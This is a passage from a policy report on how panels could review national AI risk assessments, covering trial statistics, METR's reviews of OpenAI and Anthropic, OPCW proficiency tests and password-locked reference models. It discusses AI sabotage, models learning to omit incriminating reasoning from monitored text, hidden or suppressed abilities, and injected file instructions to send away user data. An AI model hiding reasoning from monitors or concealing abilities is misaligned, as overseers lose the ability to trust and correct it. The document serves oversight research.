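| Wrong model version | Rarely | If it names the version and settings | Usually | Sometimes | Usually, for the test watched |
| Unsuitable tasks | Rarely | Partly, from descriptions | Yes, from the tasks themselves | Explains why testers chose them | Adds little |
| Dropped results | No | Rarely | If the logs or plan mention the missing test | Perhaps the best chance | No |
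| Thresholds set afterwards | No | Only if it includes a dated plan | Yes, if the date is reliable | Sometimes | No, for past tests |

Reviewers can spot a small sample from the state's report alone, and watching a test adds almost nothing on that point. Watching a test is the best way to judge a team's skill at elicitation, but it can't reveal results that the state dropped last year. A panel that can win only one concession should choose based on the flaw that worries it most. If it doubts the testers' skill, it should ask to watch them work, and if it doubts their honesty, it should probably ask for the logs and interviews.

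Medical research offers some evidence that reviewers find more false data when they can see the raw data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had each patient's records and in 2% of the others. Part of this difference may be due to selection, because he at first requested records only for trials he already suspected.

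Dated plans are useful only if they are detailed. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, examined 209 trials submitted to the same journal. Of these, 93% had been registered in advance, but only 5% had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to compare with what the researchers later did. A state could easily do better by writing down, before testing starts, every test it intends to run and the result that would count as serious, and giving the panel a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint discloses nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone edits the file. When the panel eventually reads the plan, it will be able to spot any missing test or changed threshold.

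Reviewers at any access level can also compare the state's report with other sources. Krawec (2026) argues in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that nuclear safeguards work because of this kind of cross-checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares a state's confidential declarations with the agency's inspection data and with open sources. An AI panel would have no inspection data, but it could read the developer's published results. If the developer reports a much higher score than the state on the same questions, the state's testers probably did a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities or had a different version of the model.

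### What "no significant difference" can hide

Reviewers can detect an undersized trial with a short calculation. Suppose a state reports a trial with 76 people in each group, and the model really doubles the rate at which people complete the task, from 5% to 10%. On average, the trial will produce about four successes in the group without the model and eight in the group with it.

The difference between two such groups varies by chance from trial to trial. Its standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 76], or about 4.3 percentage points. Under the most common rule, a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference counts as significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.3 points. The true difference is 5 points, or 1.18 standard errors, so the trial will detect the doubling only when chance adds at least another 0.78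 standard errors, which happens about 22% of the time. In the other 78% of trials, the government could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference.

A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would raise the chance of detection to about 32%. To reach 80%, a common target, the two-sided test would need about 430 people in each group. For this calculation, a reviewer needs the group size, the baseline success rate and a decision about how much uplift would be worrying. The full report should contain all of these.

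These numbers are close to those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where four of the 77 novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The researchers had expected 40.4% of the model group and 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that gap. The tasks were much harder than they had expected, so the trial had less statistical power than planned.

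The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio. "No significant difference" would be an accurate summary of this main result, but it would omit that the data are compatible both with models cutting novices' success by three-quarters and with models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The other results lean towards some uplift. The pooled analysis behind the 1.4-fold estimate also gives about an 86% probability that the models helped at all. A larger share of the model group succeeded at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, when each step is compared separately, and this group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Since the researchers decided to pool the tasks only after the fact, a careful panel would treat the estimate as a reason to run a larger trial. Even so, a government could fairly cite the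 upper end of the estimate's range, 2.62, as evidence that these models, used by these novices, were unlikely to triple success on a typical task.

Reviewers would miss some of the trial's weaknesses without the protocol and the logs. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about six weeks into the eight-week trial, so "mid-2025 models" covers several versions. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. The transcripts show that models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling pieces of DNA, one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

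The researchers also lowered the success threshold for producing the virus fivefold after the trial had ended, because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied put the original threshold out of reach. They made the change before they knew which participants had used a model. A reviewer who saw only the final threshold would not have known about the change, and one who saw both thresholds but not the dates might have suspected the researchers of changing it to suit the result.

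### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose a panel reads two-page summaries from 1,000 testing programmes, 300 of which are weak. Flaws are easy to leave out of two pages, so 90% of the weak programmes produce a clean summary, with no visible flaws, compared with 95% of the sound ones. The panel then sees 270 clean summaries from weak programmes and 665 from sound ones. A programme with a clean summary therefore has a 29% chance of being weak, barely below the 30% the panel would have assumed before reading it.

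Now suppose that every programme runs a test the panel chose, and passes if the panel sees nothing seriously wrong with how the team runs the test. Sound programmes still pass 95% of the time, but weak ones pass only 30%. Then 665 sound programmes and 90 weak ones pass, so only 12% of the programmes that pass are weak.

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for national AI testing. The witnessed test helps only because weak programmes have a low pass rate, which a state could raise by rehearsing. If weak programmes passed 70% of the time, they would account for 24% of the passes. To limit rehearsal, the panel should announce its choice of test as late as it can.

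Failing the test would also be informative. With the original rates, 210 weak programmes and 35 sound ones would fail, so a programme that failed would have an 86% chance of being weak. Because one failure in seven would come from a sound programme, it would be sensible to offer a second test before criticising a government in public.

### What to conclude when a state refuses access

States will refuse some requests, and the panel has to decide what to infer from a refusal. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave an argument for assuming the worst. Their argument was mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but it also applies to governments that know the quality of their tests.

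If programmes range evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and no state shows its logs, a reader will assume that each programme is average, at 50. Any state with a programme above 50 then gains by opening its logs. Once those states have done so, the remaining programmes average only 25, so every state above 25 gains by opening its logs too. This continues until only the worst programmes have closed logs, so readers are right to take closed logs as a sign of a poor programme.

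The argument depends on a state being able to withhold its evidence but not fake it. If a state with a programme of quality 20 can hand over doctored logs that look like those of a programme of quality 90, it will do so, and openness will no longer show that a programme is good. A public summary is nearly this easy to fake. A witnessed test is much harder to fake, so reviewers should give more weight to a refusal to allow one than to a refusal to expand a summary.

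The argument also fails when states have innocent reasons for secrecy. Suppose that 30 of 100 states have weak programmes and 70 have sound ones, and that the law forbids 40% of each group from showing their logs. The other states with sound programmes show theirs, while all those with weak programmes refuse because the logs would expose the weakness. Refusals then come from 30 states with weak programmes and 28 with sound ones, so a refusal raises the probability that a programme is weak from 30% to 52%. It would raise it to 100% if no state had an innocent reason to refuse, but to only 35% if 80% did. Weapons testing involves so much genuine secrecy that the real figure may well be nearer 35%.

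Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a milder rule for companies. Auditors would draw an adverse conclusion only if the company lacked an adequate justification for refusing, and someone independent would arbitrate disputes. This rule seems better for a panel that states join voluntarily, since a government with real secrets would otherwise have a good reason to stay out.

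To apply that rule, the panel would need to make innocent refusals rarer. States could agree in advance on what nobody has to show, such as the identity of intelligence sources, and on a substitute for each item. A state that cannot show the panel its transcripts from pathogen tests might show those from its chemistry tests, or let a cleared scientist from an allied country read the pathogen transcripts and answer the panel's questions. If a state also refused every substitute, secrecy would be a much less convincing explanation.

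## Experiments and cases in which reviewers worked from documents

A reviewer with full access to the evidence can still miss problems in it. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how often reviewers notice them. In a few cases closer to the work of a review panel, outsiders have reviewed an AI company's own evidence, working mostly from written material.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

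In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. About one in six found none, and nobody found more than five. The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote the paper, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

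Baxt and colleagues (1998) invented a manuscript about a migraine drug trial, containing major and minor errors. According to the medical site KevinMD (2013), they gave it to 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A review panel would mainly have to judge whether an assessment's results support its conclusions.

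The largest of the three experiments, by Schroter and colleagues (2008), also tested training. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers took part, and the researchers added nine major errors to each of three published trial reports. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic peer review, says each paper also had five minor errors.

| Experiment | Reviews | Planted errors | Average found |
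|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors (29% to 33%) |

Some errors in the Schroter experiment were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. Randomisation is a standard thing to check in a drug trial, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper mentioned the bias. Reviewers do no better at finding omissions in real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

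These experiments probably understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal errors may recommend rejection without listing the others. But this can't explain most of the result. In the Baxt experiment, the 15 reviewers who wanted to accept the paper had no such reason to stop early, yet they reported only 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

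*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials varied a lot. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the variables, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict who would review well. Whoever appoints a panel would therefore learn more by giving candidates a flawed assessment to read than by comparing their CVs.

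### How far a panel would resemble journal reviewers

Journal reviewers usually work alone, unpaid and briefly. In the one training trial that recorded their time, they spent about two hours on each manuscript. A paid panel could spend weeks on an assessment, divide it between a virologist and a statistician, and send questions to the authors. We can't tell from these experiments how much this would help, because the reviewers did not have weeks and could not ask questions.

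Having several reviewers should help, but less if they tend to miss the same flaws, as with states that share a question set. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. If four reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But if each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding half the flaws, and nobody on the panel can find the other half, the average is still 30%, yet four reviewers will together find only about 49% of the flaws. Adding more similar reviewers could not raise that above 50%. Detection varied widely between errors in the Schroter results, which suggests that real panels fall somewhere between these two cases. If so, adding a reviewer with a different specialty to a panel of four virologists would help more than adding a fifth virologist.

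In other respects, a panel would have a harder job. Reviewers of drug trials know what a good trial looks like, whereas AI testing has no settled method. The planted errors were also designed to be visible in the text. Journal reviewers do badly when the authors have made up the data, and *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* gives the example of Hwang Woo-Suk, whose two fraudulent papers on stem cells passed review at *Science*. A detection rate of about 30% is therefore a reasonable starting guess for one careful but hurried reader looking for visible flaws, but it doesn't apply to flaws that the authors have hidden.

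### What METR could and could not check at OpenAI

The closest AI case to the proposed panel is METR's review of a study that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download and alter this model, so OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the company's High level in biology or cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this by training the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below High even after this training.

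Few organisations outside the largest AI companies could repeat such work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as the reason for asking outsiders to review the method instead. States might favour a review panel for a similar reason.

METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of the tests. The results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR and the other outside reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations on elicitation and further tests that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or what an attacker could do with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

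METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a question set about laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR reasoned that a model's score on this test could decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High, so it asked for extra checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI fixed problems in the test that had inflated scores, reran all the models, and added a training set of protocols with deliberate mistakes. METR had also asked for figures that separate refusals from failures due to lack of ability, and OpenAI published results that help distinguish the two.

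OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight as adopted, including five of the six urgent ones. This is good evidence that reviewers who don't run the model themselves can improve the elicitation, provided that they see the training data and transcripts and that the testers still have time to act on their comments before the release.

OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to set out clear criteria for classing a model as High. It first replied that it makes this judgement holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not rule out that OpenAI had adjusted its criteria after seeing the results. METR suggests sharing thresholds with reviewers or the public before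 each round of tests, which would remove this doubt.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It had planned to mention differences between the draft and the published paper in its discussion of the thresholds, but OpenAI asked it to remove this because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the public cannot see how the paper changed on the point where OpenAI had been least open. Before a panel starts work, it should establish that the state may remove secrets from the panel's opinion but not criticism.

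### What METR learned by questioning Anthropic

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Two of them cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own initiative, so they are evidence about how review works rather than weapons uplift.

The first review took about ten weeks in 2025. It examined *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning overconfident.

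METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities and that METR knew of any special tools or settings that improved its performance. The developer knows these things, but a reader can't work them out from test scores. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency but provided very little evidence.

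METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading that text. Training that penalises a model for what it writes there may teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR could not have found this by reading documents, because Anthropic had not known it.

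METR had to take other answers on trust. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models. Anthropic supported this with an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4. It explained some of its method, but METR could not verify the estimate.

The next review, of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes requests for more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic's answers resolved some of METR's concerns and raised others. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at the task than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected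 problems in the other experiments. A panel should reason the same way, because even an error that overstates the danger is a sign of careless work.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic also had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

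In March, METR objected that this overstated the result. Anthropic's published documents showed that five of the 16 had at first answered that it was likely or already possible. METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them again. It then reviewed a second Anthropic report that relied on the same survey, and learned from the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated an inaccurate account in its first review, and corrected it only because Anthropic disclosed this.

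For the second review, Anthropic also gave METR the list of survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so employees whose estimates were 45% and 0.1% would have given the same answer. A heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied higher risk. Most of these faults are easy to spot in the questionnaire but hard to spot from the result alone, which was that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could do the job.

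METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without this evidence.

A review panel that runs no tests would often be in that position. It could say that a state's evidence does not support its conclusion, but it might be unable to tell whether the conclusion was true. That finding would still be useful, since the government would have to find better evidence or make a weaker claim. If the model were not yet on sale, the panel would also lack evidence from months of public use.

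Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but did not. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. It has since made more progress toward this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an industry-wide study over which the participating companies had no right of approval. METR cautions that even this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

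None of these reviews covered weapons in any depth. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's next report but had not done so. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that report disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted about eleven months, until April 2026, and around 50,000 people had access. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to report it.

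### Making model reports easier to review

Reviewers would need to ask fewer questions if reports left out less. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, STREAM, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It sets out what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including how it built and scored each test, how it elicited the model's performance, what human baseline it used, and how the results affected its conclusion. It includes a three-page template for companies to fill in. Outsiders can also use the standard to judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess the tests.

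Company reports have often lacked that detail. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the biological tests in three companies' reports and found that readers could clearly interpret only the results of benchmarks, which are question sets that a computer can mark. The reports did not give enough information to work out what scores on the other kinds of test meant. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's, so readers could not properly interpret more than half of Anthropic's tests. The other kinds of test include those that can come closer to real laboratory work. The first version of STREAM concentrates on benchmarks, so it would help least with these other tests, which were the worst reported.

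States could adopt a similar template for national assessments. A blank under "human baseline" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in a 200-page report, and journal reviewers are evidently poor at noticing such omissions. But a high score on such a standard would show only that a report was complete. A team that spent just one afternoon on elicitation could score well by describing that work fully, and a dishonest team could fill in every box with false figures.

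*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, addresses this second problem by grading audits according to how much doubt they remove. It proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular AI system to continuous verification meant to withstand deliberate deception. The "moderate" audit described earlier, which includes repeating a sample of the company's tests, falls between the two. METR's reviews of Anthropic do not meet the moderate standard, since METR conducted one interview for the pilot review and did not rerun the company's tests. A panel that repeated no tests would not meet it either, even if it spent a long time reading the documents.

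These levels would let a panel state how much trust its opinion deserves. Otherwise, a minister could say "international experts reviewed our assessment" and imply that the experts had checked for deception, when they had only read a report and asked 20 questions. The panel could print the level on the first page of each opinion, next to a list of what it could not see.

### Flaws of design, effort and honesty

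Reviewers who work from documents are best at finding design flaws. Anyone who has the right document and knows what to look for can see a coarse answer scale or an unsuitable comparison. METR found several such flaws in the survey, which suggests that specialists with weeks to spend do better than journal reviewers with two hours. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody had counted the flaws in Anthropic's report beforehand. A panel should be able to catch many design flaws, but finding none would not prove that an assessment has none.

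Flaws caused by too little effort in testing are harder to find. METR could recommend better training data for gpt-oss because it had seen the existing data and the transcripts, and OpenAI was willing to do more work. But neither METR nor OpenAI could say how far a more skilled attacker would have got. Reviewers of greenhouse gas inventories can recalculate a country's totals from its data. A panel reviewing a state's AI assessment could likewise recalculate the reported statistics, but it could not work out what score the model would have reached with another month of elicitation.

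The evidence on whether reviewers can detect dishonesty is very weak. METR's questions exposed two inaccurate statements, but Anthropic supplied both corrections itself, which a government trying to mislead the panel would not do. No case here involves a developer known to have lied to its reviewers, so we can't say how often careful questioning would catch a lie. The fraud at *Science* suggests that reading alone would often miss it.

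A panel could at least measure how well it detects the first kind of flaw. A few cooperative states could each submit an extra assessment with planted errors, mixed in with the genuine assessments, and later tell the panel which errors it had missed. If the panel had found only a third of the planted errors, governments would know that a clean opinion was weak evidence that an assessment was sound, and the panel would have a good argument for more time and better access.

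## Proficiency tests for national evaluators

Testers, like reviewers, can be assessed by planting something and counting who finds it. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows, then checks their answers. Medical and water laboratories routinely take such tests, as do the laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons inspectors. A similar test for AI institutes would show a review panel whether a state's testers can find a hidden ability known to be there, which the state's report cannot show.

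### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, can send samples collected by its inspectors to outside laboratories that it has designated as competent. Any laboratory in a member state can apply, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The applicant normally needs accreditation to a general quality standard, and it must pass the OPCW's proficiency tests and keep passing them. One series of tests covers environmental samples such as soil, and another covers biomedical samples.

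For each environmental test, one experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps evaluate the results. The first laboratory spikes the samples by adding a few chemicals connected with chemical weapons. According to Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*, participants receive six containers in two sets of three. Each set has a spiked sample, a blank of similar material with nothing added, and a control containing control chemicals. The participants know the scenario but not which chemicals to look for. Often one or two of the chemicals are missing from the databases that chemists use to identify them.

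A laboratory has 15 days after the samples arrive to send its report. OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) require it to identify each chemical by at least two techniques that agree, and to attach all supporting data. The laboratory gains one point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses. If it reports a chemical that is not in the sample and could not have formed there, it fails the whole test. The penalty is severe, probably because a false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a state.

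The OPCW now awards letter grades. A laboratory gets an A for identifying every chemical with enough data, a B for all but one, a C for more than half and a D for less than half. A false positive or a late report earns an F. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have earned three As, or two As and a B, on its last three tests. If a designated laboratory falls short, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status, and in either case it stops sending the laboratory real samples. A laboratory that made errors must also explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test.

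Counting three tests together makes the standard much stricter. With seven chemicals in each test, a laboratory may miss only one of 21. If a laboratory has a 98% chance of finding each chemical, independently of the others, its chance of meeting the standard is 0.98²¹ + 21 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁰, or 93%. A second laboratory with a 90% chance of finding each one would have a 36% chance of meeting it. The two would be much harder to tell apart on a single test, where the first would have a 99% chance of an A or a B and the second an 85% chance.

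### How often laboratories fall short

The three most recent sets of environmental results show that even specialised laboratories often make mistakes.

| Test | Regular participants | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th, October 2024 to March 2025 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 57th, April to August 2025 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 58th, October 2025 to March 2026 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

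Only 21 of these 66 entries earned an A. Some laboratories entered more than once, and many were not designated. After the 58th test, 29 laboratories in 24 states held designated status, but four of those laboratories were under suspension.

The grades also depend on which chemicals the organiser chooses. In the 56th test, all 16 laboratories that submitted a report but did not earn an A missed the same chemical (OPCW, 2025). The 57th test included a close chemical relative, and at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that submitted reports missed it (OPCW, 2025). The 58th test included nothing from that family, and nearly half of the participants got an A. Different laboratories took part each time, so the chemicals may not explain all of the change in grades. Still, laboratories in many countries evidently have the same blind spots, as states would if they borrowed one another's question sets.

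In the 57th test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but got an F for reporting one that was not there. OPCW (2026) reports that in the 58th test, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven but got a D because its data were insufficient to support any of them. False positives can be more common than these recent results suggest, as OPCW (2022) counted seven in the 51st test.

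States that distrust each other take these tests together. Chinese, Iranian, Russian, British and American laboratories all took part in the 58th test, and the OPCW published each laboratory's grade by name. For a biomedical test in 2026, the OPCW arranged for a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). This is encouraging for an AI version of the tests, although these states all belong to a treaty that depends on working laboratories, and no such treaty exists for AI.

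### Radioactive and biological samples

The commission preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs regular exercises for the radionuclide laboratories that support its monitoring stations. The laboratories receive material that imitates what an air filter might collect after a nuclear explosion, and must identify the radioactive substances in it and measure how much of each it contains. Participants in OPCW tests mainly have to identify what is present. An AI institute would need both to identify what a model can do and to measure how reliably it does it, because a model that occasionally solves a step towards a weapon calls for a different response from one that nearly always does.

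Biology has a looser system. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons using laboratories that states have nominated to a roster. National institutes, including Germany's Robert Koch Institute, organise quality-assurance exercises in which such laboratories analyse samples of bacteria, viruses or toxins. These exercises mainly help laboratories to improve, and a state can nominate a laboratory that has never passed one. The OPCW is slowly building a stricter system for toxins. OPCW (2026) lists seven exercises and one trial test between 2016 and 2024, followed by a second trial on ricin that ended in March 2026. An official test for AI evaluators could easily take as long to develop.

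The organiser of such a test would probably want accreditation under ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for bodies that run proficiency tests. The standard covers, among other things, whether all participants receive equivalent samples, how the organiser establishes the right answer, and how it discourages collusion. The Dutch accreditation council has accredited the OPCW's laboratory to run its tests under this standard. Eurofins, a commercial testing company, also sends participants pairs of almost identical samples without revealing the small difference between them. Participants who knew that two samples were identical might nudge their readings together and appear more consistent than they are.

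### The AI institutes' joint exercises

AI institutes have tested models together, but they have never checked their results against a known answer. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

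The first joint exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, invented facts in the model's answers, and performance in several languages. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

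The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. The United Kingdom led the strand on cyber attacks, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's strand, two unnamed models used simulated tools to attempt 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In one type of task, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked those judgements.

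These exercises give very little idea of how far national institutes would disagree about the same model. In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore ran the main tests for everybody, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. Other members translated tasks and marked results. If the Japanese and Kiswahili scores differed, the cause could be the model's command of the language, the translation or the person marking, and none of these would show which institute was better at testing. The reported "discrepancy rate" is the share of tasks on which the human marker and the model acting as judge disagreed, so it does not compare institutes.

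The cyber strand came closer to a comparison, because three members ran evaluations, including the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The published results include separate analyses of prompt variations and of bugs in the agents' virtual machines, either of which could give two institutes different scores for the same model. But Seah and colleagues explain that the network was mainly studying methods and that the scores were secondary.

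Markers can also disagree about what counts as safe. In the third exercise, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or carried out a harmful instruction. Singapore and South Korea returned to this question in June 2026 with a joint evaluation of agents on 12 routine office and web tasks. Their report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), notes that automated and human marking may be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context. A proficiency test would need tasks with indisputable answers, or it would partly measure how well each institute guessed the organiser's opinions.

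*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from marking results to writing tasks, including ten on fraud for the third exercise, but the study found no record of it running a model. Taking part therefore doesn't show that an institute could carry out an assessment alone. The OPCW lets newcomers enter as ungraded trial participants, as Kenyan and Tanzanian laboratories did in the 58th test.

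The study lists no published network exercise after the third, but the members completed their first guide to good practice at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guide covers elicitation, record-keeping, and the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable. A shared procedure would make a proficiency test fairer to mark, but would not show which institutes can follow it well.

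### A reference model with a hidden ability

An organiser could build the AI equivalent of a spiked sample by taking a model that anyone can download and training it in a harmless skill. For example, the organiser could invent a laboratory instrument, write a long manual for it and train the model to diagnose its faults. Diagnosing them resembles the troubleshooting that makes real laboratory work hard, but it gives no help with a weapon. Nobody can look up the answers, since the instrument doesn't exist.

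The organiser then trains the model to refuse questions about the instrument, or to answer them badly, unless the tester elicits the ability properly. Researchers already make "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The organiser knows the phrase, so it can measure the model's best performance.

Every national institute would receive this reference model, a blank trained in the same way on unrelated material, and a control model whose ability is easy to see, to check that the institute's equipment works. The institutes would know the subject but not which model has the hidden ability. They might have the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice suggests, and would return their logs and a success rate for each model. To discourage copying, the organiser could borrow the Eurofins idea and give different institutes versions with slightly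 different levels of ability.

The stand-in task would also avoid much of the secrecy that limits document-only review, so Chinese and American panel members could read the same logs and see how each institute worked. A state could protect an elicitation method by keeping it out of the test, although its grade might then understate its skill.

As an invented example, suppose the hidden ability lets the reference model solve 60 of 100 tasks, and the blank solves 5 by guessing. Five institutes send in the following results.

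| Institute | Reference model (true rate 60%) | Blank (true rate 5%) | What the logs show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 5% | Fine-tuning and repeated attempts | Found and measured |
| 2 | 41% | 4% | Careful prompting, no fine-tuning | Found but understated |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | A day of questions, mostly refused | Missed |
| 4 | 62% | 35% | Prompts that gave away some answers | False positive |
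| 5 | 59% | 5% | No logs returned | No credit |

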